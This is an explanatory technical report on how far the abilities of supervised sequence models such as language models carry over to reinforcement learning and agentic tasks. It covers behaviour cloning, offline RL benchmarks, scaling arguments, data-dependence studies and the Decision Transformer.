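# How far the abilities of supervised sequence models carry over to reinforcement learning and agentic tasks

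## Background: predicting a sequence and learning from reward

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. An item may be a word, a chess move or a command to a robot's motors. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are sequence models of text, and they gain much of their ability by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), a network takes actions and receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers have traditionally used RL for games, robot control and other problems in which one decision affects the next.

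Language models can translate, write code and answer exam questions, although nobody trained them separately for each task. The question is whether that success should make us more confident that prediction can also solve the problems usually given to RL, including the long tasks that software agents now carry out. The answer depends, in each case, on what the training data contained, what prediction achieved with it, and what reward added.

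### Predicting the next item

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then looks up which token actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that this token becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the log-loss, in the form that *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives for a prompt $x$ and a recorded continuation $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

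$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities. Suppose a document reads "The president of the United States in 2006 was George". The loss at "George" is 0.69 if the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses nearly the same sentence to show what a network does after only this training. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied the name George W. Bush and then produced more text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar of 2009, as if it were continuing a web page. Models learn to answer a question and then stop through later training.

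Supervised learning trains a model on recorded examples of the right output. Next-token prediction fits that description, but nobody has to label the examples, because the right output is the next token in the text. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classifies it as "self-supervised" learning for that reason. The loss is the same either way, so this report uses "supervised" for both.

### Acting for reward

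In RL, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment returns a new state and a reward $r$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are the directions it can move, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

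The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. Because later rewards are discounted, the walker gets a higher return by reaching a reward sooner. Murphy calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

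This objective doesn't specify the correct action at each step, so training has to infer from the returns of many episodes which turn the walker should have taken at a given junction. Training also needs some successful episodes to start from. A walker that begins with random steps in a large maze may never find the exit, in which case every return is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

Murphy adds a complication found in nearly all real tasks: the agent sees only part of its environment. A walker in a maze, for example, may see only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could occur in several places that each require a different move. The agent then needs some memory of what it saw earlier. A sequence model has that memory, up to the length of its input, because its input is the history.

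### One network, either kind of training

A policy turns a state into probabilities over actions, and a language model turns a stretch of text into probabilities over tokens. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, take the correspondence literally: the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. On that reading a language model already is a policy, and one can train the same network by either method. The two methods move the weights in these directions:

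$$\text{supervised:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

$$\text{RL (policy gradient):}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ appears in both the supervised gradient and the policy gradient. It is the change in the weights that would make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Supervised training takes its actions from a fixed dataset $D$, while the policy gradient takes them from the network's own behaviour. The policy gradient also multiplies the term by the advantage $A$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Zhu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of the policy gradient, with fixed data and an advantage of 1 for every recorded action. *Distill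 Where You Fail* (2026) reaches the same result and classes supervised training as "off-policy" RL, meaning that the sequences come from a teacher rather than the learner.

The algebra can make supervised learning and reinforcement learning look more similar than they are. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that one can rewrite the supervised loss as an average over the model's own choices of next token, but the text before each choice still comes from the demonstration. The model therefore trains only on situations the demonstrator reached. If the demonstrator never makes a particular mistake, the demonstrations don't show how to recover from it, and the model may well make that mistake.

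Supervised training gives every recorded action a constant weight of 1, so a detour in the recording counts as much as the direct route. RL weights actions by their advantages, which can be negative, so it can make an action less likely if it led to a bad outcome. Lambert describes the same contrast for chatbots. Supervised tuning moves the model towards a given text one token at a time, whereas RL from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole responses and also trains the model to avoid some kinds of response.

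### The maze, recorded and explored

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy from records of what a demonstrator did. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and warns that the result depends heavily on the quality of the recorded behaviour. The cloning loss is the log-loss above, with actions in place of tokens. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the pretraining of language models as behaviour cloning on web text, which makes the people who wrote that text the demonstrators.

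Give a cloning method recordings of a competent walker and it should produce something like a competent walker. Give it recordings of a random walker and it will produce a random walker, even if a few of the runs happened to end at the exit, because rewards play no part in the loss. (Return conditioning, which tells the network during training what score followed each action, is a way of letting them in without leaving supervised learning.)

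Offline RL uses the same fixed recordings but takes reward into account. A common approach is to work backwards from the exit, estimating the value of each place, which is the return a good walker could expect from there. A place one step from the exit gets a value near 1, the place before it slightly less, and so on. These steps need not come from the same recording. If one run goes from the entrance to a crossing and then into a dead end, and another goes from the crossing to the exit, the estimates connect the useful parts into a route that neither run followed. RL researchers call this stitching.

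In online RL, the learner moves through the maze itself and learns from recordings of its own current policy. It therefore finds out what happens when it takes a wrong corridor, and it reaches new parts of the maze as it improves. This requires a great many attempts, which are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on a real robot.

Mazes of this kind are a standard test. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare cloning with five offline RL methods on three sets of recordings. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk to assigned places in a maze, and the cloned policy received the destination as an extra input. The share of successful attempts in the smallest maze was as follows.

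| Recordings | Behaviour cloning | Best offline RL method |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy expert, walking from one random goal to the next | 29% | 96% |
| Short purposeful walks of at most four cells | 45% | 94% |
| Random directions, changed every ten steps, with much added noise | 2% | 37% |

The bottom row fits the account above: cloning learned almost nothing from random wandering, while offline RL learned something. It is more surprising that cloning reached only 29% with the competent walker. This is probably because the walker kept changing destination, so the recorded path between two places often includes a detour, which the clone reproduces. The short walks contain fewer detours, but they have to be joined up. In the next larger maze the order reverses, with 24% for the clone of the long recordings and 3% for the clone of the short ones. Offline RL also has limits here, since all six methods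 scored zero in the smallest maze when the robot had to work from camera images and the data were random.

The recorded robots had learned to move their legs using soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm. A network that learns only from recordings can therefore depend on RL that someone else did earlier to produce behavior worth recording.

Estimating values from fixed data is difficult, and cloning sometimes works better than offline RL. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, found that offline RL can win by a wide margin under certain conditions, including sparse rewards and noisy data, in some cases even when the demonstrations are expert. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, got more mixed results. On simulated walking and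 running tasks, cloning did best with only the top 20 to 40% of the recordings and got worse when they added the rest. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, though, cloning succeeded 57% of the time, while conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline RL method, succeeded 35% of the time at best.

### Fine-tuning and agentic tasks

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of data. Lambert distinguishes the kinds used for language models by their training signal. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example responses to imitate. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, uses human judgements of which response is better. RL with verifiable rewards scores answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. After such training, another 405-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, answered the prompt about the president in 2006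 with two sentences on George W. Bush and his terms of office, and then stopped. All of these methods change the model's weights, unlike in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task only from what is in its input.

Much of this fine-tuning concerns single answers. Zhang and colleagues formalize preference tuning as a decision problem of length one, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. An agentic task has many steps, and each action can change the model's next input. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, the model opens a file, reads it, runs a command, gets an error message, edits a line and tries again, and it never has the whole program in view. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats tool calls and code as the actions in such tasks, with a single reward at the end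 if the task succeeded. These tasks have the same structure as the maze, but the model moves through text.

Demonstrations are harder to obtain for agentic tasks. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that complete records of how a person does such work, including, for instance, every search and false start in writing a research report, are prohibitively expensive to produce and often impossible. They consider this the main reason developers turned to RL for agents. Their survey favors RL throughout, and how far imitation can get before the records run out has to be judged from individual cases.

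### What "transfer" can mean

People who say that the success of language models will or will not carry over to RL problems may be making any of several claims.

In one sense, "transfer" means reusing a training method. Training a large network to predict the next item worked for text, and the same method may work for records of games or robot movements, using a new network that was not trained on text. Bhargava and colleagues use the word this way when they describe the Decision Transformer as part of an attempt to transfer the success of Transformers to offline RL. Transformers are the network design behind language models, and the Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions.

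Another claim is that the weights of a trained language model may contain knowledge that helps in a game or a kitchen, such as the fact that keys open doors. Sang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps with exploration, because classical RL starts from a random policy and spends most of its effort on worthless attempts, whereas a pretrained model starts with plausible ones. A fair test compares a pretrained network with one that has the same architecture but starts from random weights.

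Language models improved smoothly and fairly predictably as developers added parameters, data and computing power, but it is unclear whether the same holds for control. Bhargava and colleagues found that five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average score on Atari video games 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, but a single comparison on one family of games is not enough to show a smooth trend.

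The cases ahead test different claims. The Decision Transformer and the chess networks that learn from records of play test claims about method. Experiments that use text-trained networks to control simulated bodies and robots test claims about knowledge, and the networks that play many games at once mainly test claims about scale. Language-model agents are the hardest to interpret because they combine a method, a store of knowledge and enormous scale, and most of the recent ones have also been trained with RL.

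## The argument from language models, and the objection that the data did the work

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of Internet text, but it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic when given a few worked examples in its input. Much of the argument that sequence models should do well at RL problems starts from this result.

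### Why prediction might lead to general ability

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) took GPT-3 as support for an old idea about neural networks, the scaling hypothesis. Its strong form holds that once researchers have a network design they can enlarge and apply to almost anything, they need only train bigger versions on more varied data. On this view, sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on everything in the data.

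Gwern argues that predicting text requires more than the statistics of text, based on how the loss falls during training. The loss is measured in bits per character, and a model that guesses at random needs 8. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2, its sentences begin to make sense. People get close to 0.7 on the same task.

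The later gains in prediction are small and hard to get. In a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things, always picking the right pronoun instead of guessing improves prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone died ten sentences ago improves it by far less. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people consists of such cases, and that a network that closes it must therefore have learned about causes, intentions and logic.

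Gwern argues that with enough data, a network does better to learn a general procedure than to memorise answers. A table of a few thousand sums is simpler than a general procedure for addition, so a network will learn the table first. But the Internet contains far too many sums for such a table, so the procedure becomes the simpler way to predict them. The data must be varied as well as large for this argument to hold. Gwern cites a parallel from RL, where agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned each level separately, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had not seen.

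Gwern had doubts about this argument before GPT-3. It covers what a perfect predictor would have to know, but not whether anyone could get close to building one. Getting close might have required more text than exists, or networks many orders of magnitude larger. GPT-3 mattered because its loss continued to fall roughly as predicted from earlier measurements, and new abilities came with the lower loss.

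The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this but disputed the last step, that affordable increases in scale make models much more capable. On most of the benchmark tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with examples in its input did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model 500 times smaller. Either the examples brought out only part of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added little, and nost thought nobody could tell which. Larger models also get better at identifying the intended task from a prompt, and a benchmark score combines that ability with skill at the task itself.

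### Asking for better behaviour than the record shows

Gwern wrote mainly about text, but the robotics researcher Eric Jang applied the same outlook directly to RL in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). Jang starts from the premise that varied data matters more than clever design, so the best training method is the one that absorbs varied data fastest. Supervised learning does this very well, and Jang argues that RL does it badly.

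Suppose a robot has to learn millions of tasks. If an expert could name the best action in any situation, each label would point the weights in a useful direction. Without the expert, the robot has to try its current policy and average the results over many starting situations and many random choices of action before it knows which way to adjust. Jang's rough estimate, which the essay itself calls hand-wavy, is that the number of trial runs needed for an equally reliable adjustment grows with

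$$H(s_0) \times H(a)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied something is, $s_0$ is the starting situation and $a$ is the action. The cost therefore rises with the variety that a general-purpose robot needs. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 needed millions of examples in each training batch to bring the noise down to an acceptable level.

Offline RL avoids the trial runs, but it trains a network towards targets computed by a copy of that network, which can make training unstable. Jang reports that colleagues found two such methods harder to get working on large robot datasets than plain behaviour cloning. This evidence is anecdotal, and the comparisons in the previous section did not consistently favour either approach.

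Jang's alternative is to learn every policy in the data, good and bad, with a label $g$ that describes each one, and then to ask for the one you want:

$$\text{train } \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g) \text{ on many } g, \quad \text{then act with } \pi_\theta(a \mid s, g^*)$$

The label could be a destination, a sentence in English or a score, such as the return, which the Decision Transformer uses. The method depends on the network behaving sensibly for a request $g^*$ that it never saw in training. If the recorded walks through a maze took 40 to 60 steps, a request for 20 might produce a shorter route or nonsense, because the training loss never covered that request.

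Jang gives two examples as evidence that such requests can work. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, drew a banana performing stand-up comedy, and Jang thinks no training image showed one. The other example, a method called D-REX, is closer to control. It adds increasing amounts of noise to a mediocre policy's actions and trains a network to rank the recordings, on the assumption that more noise means worse results. Jang reports that the network's ranking extends to behaviour better than anything the original policy produced. This goes beyond the demonstrator, but the ranking only estimates reward, and a separate step must still find the actions that score well.

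Supporters also make a more general argument about the ceiling on imitation. It seems natural that a clone can't outdo its best demonstrator. A network that predicts whole recordings, however, learns how the world responds as well as what the demonstrators did, so it could in principle stitch together a route through the maze that no walker took. On this view the limit is the conditional structure of the data, meaning everything the data reveals about what follows what. (Supporters cite the Decision Transformer as having done this with random recordings, a claim that needs checking against its experiments.)

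The ceiling argument addresses what information is present, but not whether next-item training extracts it. As nost points out, a model that predicts a careless writer's work must also predict the writer's mistakes. Good prediction therefore doesn't produce good behaviour by default, and the model has to respond as intended when asked for good behaviour.

### Text already records people thinking and acting

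The data-distribution objection starts from the view that pretraining is behaviour cloning, which supporters of the argument such as Gwern also hold. The people in the training text, real and fictional, make plans, prove theorems, give instructions and correct each other's mistakes. A network that predicts their words well will pick up some of their planning and reasoning. So the objector is not surprised when a chatbot pursues a goal over several paragraphs, since Internet text is full of people pursuing goals.

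The stronger form of the objection is that most of the ability comes from imitation. If the text contains a reply in some context, training makes the model more likely to give that reply in that context, whereas a person who hears it might ask what the speaker meant. People can also predict what someone else would say without adopting it themselves, but next-token training turns the prediction directly into the model's own output.

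Most control problems lack a comparable record. People write that they picked up a cup, but almost nobody writes down how hard each finger pressed. A new video game has no archive of expert play when it comes out.

Some sceptics therefore argue that fast progress with transformers is a poor guide to future progress in RL. Their reasons are that translation and storytelling are directly connected to predicting tokens, whereas learning from rare and noisy rewards is a different problem, and that the branches of neural-network research have advanced at very different speeds. The usual reply is that methods spread between branches, with the Decision Transformer as the standard example, and that someone could build an agent around a good enough predictor. Methods clearly do spread, but it is disputed whether the results carry over with them.

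The objection also applies to data that does not come from people. A network can learn a good deal about proteins by predicting their sequences, but natural selection had already eliminated the proteins that failed. Similarly, the simulated robots in the previous section had learned to walk through RL before anyone recorded them. In its most general form, the objection is that an earlier process did the trial and error, and the network learned from the results by predicting them.

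### How closely ability follows the data

If models owe their abilities to recorded text, they should do better on tasks and answers that are common in it, even when frequency is unrelated to difficulty. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the Internet than a shift of 12, though the procedure is the same.

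GPT-4 correctly decoded a message whose letters had each been shifted 13 places in the alphabet: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a 12-place shift, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. The larger tests showed the same pattern.

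| Task for GPT-4 | What differed | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | How probable the answer is as English | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | How probable the answer is as English | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with the 13-place cipher | How probable the input is as English | 21% | 11% |

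These figures support a moderate version of the objection. A model that could only repeat its data would score close to zero on reversing an improbable list of words, but GPT-4 got 53%. It had learned something like a procedure, but a bias toward likely answers caused errors. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the models to struggle, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about everyday use.

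Both models are now old, and a system that had extensive RL is a more useful comparison. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI trained with RL to work through problems in steps. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second. The gap returned on a harder version of the sorting task, and cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so it is hard to credit the improvement to reward alone, but the improvement is what one would expect if reward for correct answers reduced the influence of the training text.

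A difficulty with all such tests is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training data contained. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on an artificial language. They were studying chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each problem was a string of letters and a list of operations to perform on it. One operation moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

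Two operations give four possible two-step problems, and the researchers chose which of these to train a model on. When tested on the kinds of problem it had been trained on, the model got both the steps and the answer right 100% of the time. When it was trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth, its accuracy was 0.01%. When one or both operations were also new, its accuracy was zero.

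On the missing fourth combination, the model wrote the correct steps every time but almost never gave the correct final answer. In another test, the model had practised the two operations in one order and had to do them in the other. It always wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer. The order doesn't change the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the model could follow the procedure it had practised and still reach the correct string. Models that had practised on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

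Zhao and colleagues conclude that how far a test departs from the training data governs whether this kind of reasoning works. They back the experiments with a bound on the average loss in the test:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ measures the difference between training and test data, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. For a combination the model has never seen, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$. Since no loss exceeds $B$, the bound then allows any result from perfect success to complete failure, so the argument has to rely on the experiments.

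Those experiments are well controlled but very narrow. Gwern's argument predicts memorisation when there are only three combinations to learn, because so few are easy to memorise. Model size made little difference between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and two ordinary language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the artificial language. That is some evidence that scale alone doesn't help when the data is this uniform. However, the models generally picked up a missing combination quickly once it made up 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They had probably already learned the individual operations and needed very little data to connect them.

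### New combinations of recorded parts

The main reply to the objection is that language is systematic. Its parts combine according to rules, and there are vastly more possible combinations than anyone has written down. A model that predicts new sentences well has to learn how the parts combine. For example, a chatbot can sensibly discuss a giraffe stuck in the revolving door of a bank, although probably no document describes that scene, and most useful prompts are new in the same sense.

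Work on small models shows that this ability depends a good deal on how the model gets to its answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared transformers that learned to write out intermediate steps with ones that learned to answer directly. On one sorting task, those that wrote out steps solved 92% of problems outside the training distribution, compared with 18% for those that answered directly. Both kinds failed on a harder task that required tracking several sets of candidates and finding what they had in common.

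Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, offer an explanation. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can get from English to German in two familiar steps, even if it has never seen the two languages paired. For a task of $T$ steps, with $k$ tokens written at each step, they prove that

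$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{B\,k}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ and $B$ is again the largest possible loss. The task as a whole can be entirely new. What matters is how well the model does on each step, and the errors can add up as the chain gets longer. In their experiments, models trained on short chains handled longer ones, provided the written steps kept explicit track of where the problem stood.

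This is compatible with the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. In the proof, the current state contains everything the next step requires, and each step resembles one from training. In the artificial language, the model also had to read which operation came next, and it had never seen that operation follow itself. It probably failed because the familiar step appeared in a new context.

The same condition is harder to meet in control tasks. The bound gets worse if the steps in the task differ from those in training, and Liang and colleagues say their result gives no guarantee about how far a model's own output drifts from the correct path. A robot can drift into situations that its demonstrator never reached, where the steps it learned no longer apply.

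Objectors can accept all of this about language. They distinguish a new combination, which any reader who knows the words understands at once, from a new body of ideas such as linear algebra, which takes an outsider weeks of study to absorb. Humanity built its science and technology with nobody to copy from, and objectors doubt that any number of language models, sealed off from new human data, would do the same. Nobody has run that experiment, so it illustrates their position but isn't evidence for it. It narrows the disagreement to whether solving a control problem requires only recombining things in the record or discovering something that isn't there.

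### How much a success should change expectations

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each kind of success should count. Take two hypotheses. On the general hypothesis, large networks trained to predict will often become competent at control problems, including ones for which no good behaviour is on record. On the data hypothesis, they become competent only where the record contains the behaviour, or parts that combine into it easily. After seeing some evidence $E$,

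$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid E)}{P(\text{data} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{data})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{general})}{P(E \mid \text{data})}$$

The probabilities that follow are invented to show the size of the effects. Let $E$ be the abilities of GPT-3, and suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds. Suppose also that the general hypothesis gave $E$ a probability of 0.5 and the data hypothesis gave it 0.4, because Internet text is full of translations, sums and answered questions. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which raises the general hypothesis only from 50% to 0.5/0.9, or 56%, so GPT-3's abilities can be astonishing and still be weak evidence on this question.

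A supporter may object that the 0.4 relies on hindsight. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of when such abilities would appear, and a sceptic asked in 2019 might have said 0.1. Using 0.5 and 0.1 would raise the probability of the general hypothesis to 83%. But most people who believed in scaling would also have been less sure in advance. If they would have said 0.125, the ratio is again 1.25 and the probability returns to 56%.

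The successes with language also aren't independent of one another. The same collection of text contained the translations, the computer code and the exam answers, so if it explains one success, it largely explains the others. Counting ten successes as independent, each with a ratio of 1.25, would wrongly take the general hypothesis to 90%.

Suppose a network trained only by prediction succeeds at a control task for which no record of good behaviour exists. The probability of this might be 0.4 under the general hypothesis, lower than for GPT-3, and 0.05 under the data hypothesis. Success is then 8 times as likely under the general hypothesis, so it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 89%. Failure has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 under the two hypotheses, so it lowers the probability of the general hypothesis only from 50% to 39%. One failure is therefore weaker evidence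 than one success, although failures on several different kinds of task would add up.

Many real cases fall in between. If the recordings contain every part of a solution and the network only has to join them, the data hypothesis might give success a probability of 0.3. If the rival hypothesis gives it 0.4, success puts the probability of the rival hypothesis at 57%, hardly higher than GPT-3 did. A network that learns from expert games and plays like an expert provides similarly weak evidence. The data hypothesis has much more difficulty explaining a network that beats every player in its records without search or reward.

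The informative cases are therefore those where researchers know what the data contained, the behaviour goes beyond both the best recording and any easy combination of recordings, and no RL was used. Small experiments with games and simulated robots can meet these conditions more easily than the most capable language-model agents, whose training text is enormous and largely undisclosed.

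## The Decision Transformer: asking a sequence model for a high score

The Decision Transformer is a network of the same design as GPT that learns from recorded episodes of a game or control task. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained it to predict each recorded action from what came before it and from the score earned over the rest of the episode. To make it act, they gave it a high score as the target. This is Jang's proposal from the previous section with that score, called the return, as the label, and it is the best-known example of return conditioning. The network does no trial and error during training and never estimates how valuable a situation is.

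### How an episode becomes a sequence

An RL recording normally lists the reward after each action. Chen and colleagues replaced these rewards with the return-to-go, which is the return from that step onwards with no discount factor:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

The sum depends on the future, so one can compute it only when the episode is over, which is no obstacle with a finished recording. Each step then supplies three tokens, and the episode becomes

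$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

Suppose a maze gives a reward of −1 for every step until the exit. A recorded walk of 40 steps starts with a return-to-go of −40, followed by the position and the first move, and the next three tokens start with −39. A more direct walk from the same entrance might start with −25. The entrance therefore follows different returns-to-go in the data, and the network can learn which first moves go with each.

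The network's input is the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, with $K$ between 5 and 50 depending on the task. At each state it predicts the action that followed, and a mask hides everything later in the recording. For a game with a fixed list of joystick moves, the loss is the familiar log-loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat{R}_t, s_t, \text{earlier steps}\right)$$

For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Chen and colleagues found that training the same network to predict states and returns as well did not improve its performance.

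To use the trained network, someone chooses a target return, say −20, and puts it in front of the starting position. The network outputs a move, and the maze returns a new position and a reward of −1. A short program subtracts that reward from the target, leaving −19, and the network picks its next move with the new number in its input. This repeats until the episode ends, so the number in the input is always the return the walker still needs to meet the original target.

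Chen and colleagues chose the targets by hand. For simulated running, they mostly asked for an expert's score, and for two Atari games, they asked for about five times the best return in the recordings.

The idea of feeding in the desired reward is older than the Decision Transformer. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents that way in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Upside-down RL predicts an action from the situation and a reward, whereas many RL methods predict the reward from the situation and an action. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the procedure as ordinary supervised training with the reward as an extra input, which is set to its maximum when the agent acts. Chen and colleagues see the transformer and the long history in its input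 as the main practical differences in their method, the Decision Transformer.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced a related method, the Trajectory Transformer, in the same month. It predicts every token in the episode, including the next state and the reward, so it can generate possible continuations of an episode. It plans by beam search, which language-model developers use to find a probable sentence. Beam search extends several candidate continuations one token at a time and keeps only the best few. For control, Janner and colleagues ranked the candidates by predicted reward instead of probability. The agent carries out the first action of the top-ranked candidate and then searches again.

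Ranking plans by immediate reward can make them short-sighted, so the Trajectory Transformer also uses predicted returns-to-go, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), a thesis with a chapter on the method, reports results on par with the best earlier offline RL methods. But those results depend partly on search, so they are weaker evidence than the Decision Transformer's of what prediction can do by itself.

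### The first experiments

Chen and colleagues introduced their method with a small shortest-path problem. The task was to reach a goal node in as few steps as possible on a graph of 20 nodes, with one-way links between some of them. The training data consisted of 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert demonstrations. The network was trained only to predict, yet it produced routes close to the shortest possible. Most of these routes already appeared within a single random walk, but 15.8% were new routes that stitched together segments from different walks.

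The network had some help, however. In this experiment it also predicted the return-to-go, and Chen and colleagues multiplied its probability for each return by a factor that favoured short paths:

$$P(\hat{R}) \propto P_{\text{network}}(\hat{R}) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

Here $k$ is the path length implied by the return, and $T$ is 10. A three-step path gets a factor of $8^{10}$ and a six-step path gets $5^{10}$, which is about 110 times smaller. The network therefore generated a new, optimistic target at every node, based on what it had learned was possible from there. The ordinary Decision Transformer gets one target at the start and only subtracts from it. Chen and colleagues did not use the factor in any other experiment.

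The Decision Transformer also learned from random play in Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Random play succeeds about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the offline RL method from the background section, reached 13.3%, because it has to pass the value of reaching the door back through many steps without reward.

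That is a large improvement over the recorded behaviour, but the data already contained roughly 300 successes. When Chen and colleagues cloned only the successful episodes, the resulting policy reached 95.1%, so using the return label did no better than deleting the failures.

For Atari, the recordings came from DQN, an RL agent that had learned the games by playing them. The Decision Transformer trained on 1% of DQN's experience, or 500,000 steps per game. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional player is 100.

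| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because its score varied by nearly 100 points between three training runs. On Qbert, CQL was far ahead. Chen and colleagues took the Seaquest result as a sign that the network could sometimes extrapolate when they asked for more than the best recorded return, but its score on that game was only 2.5% of the way from random play to the professional's score.

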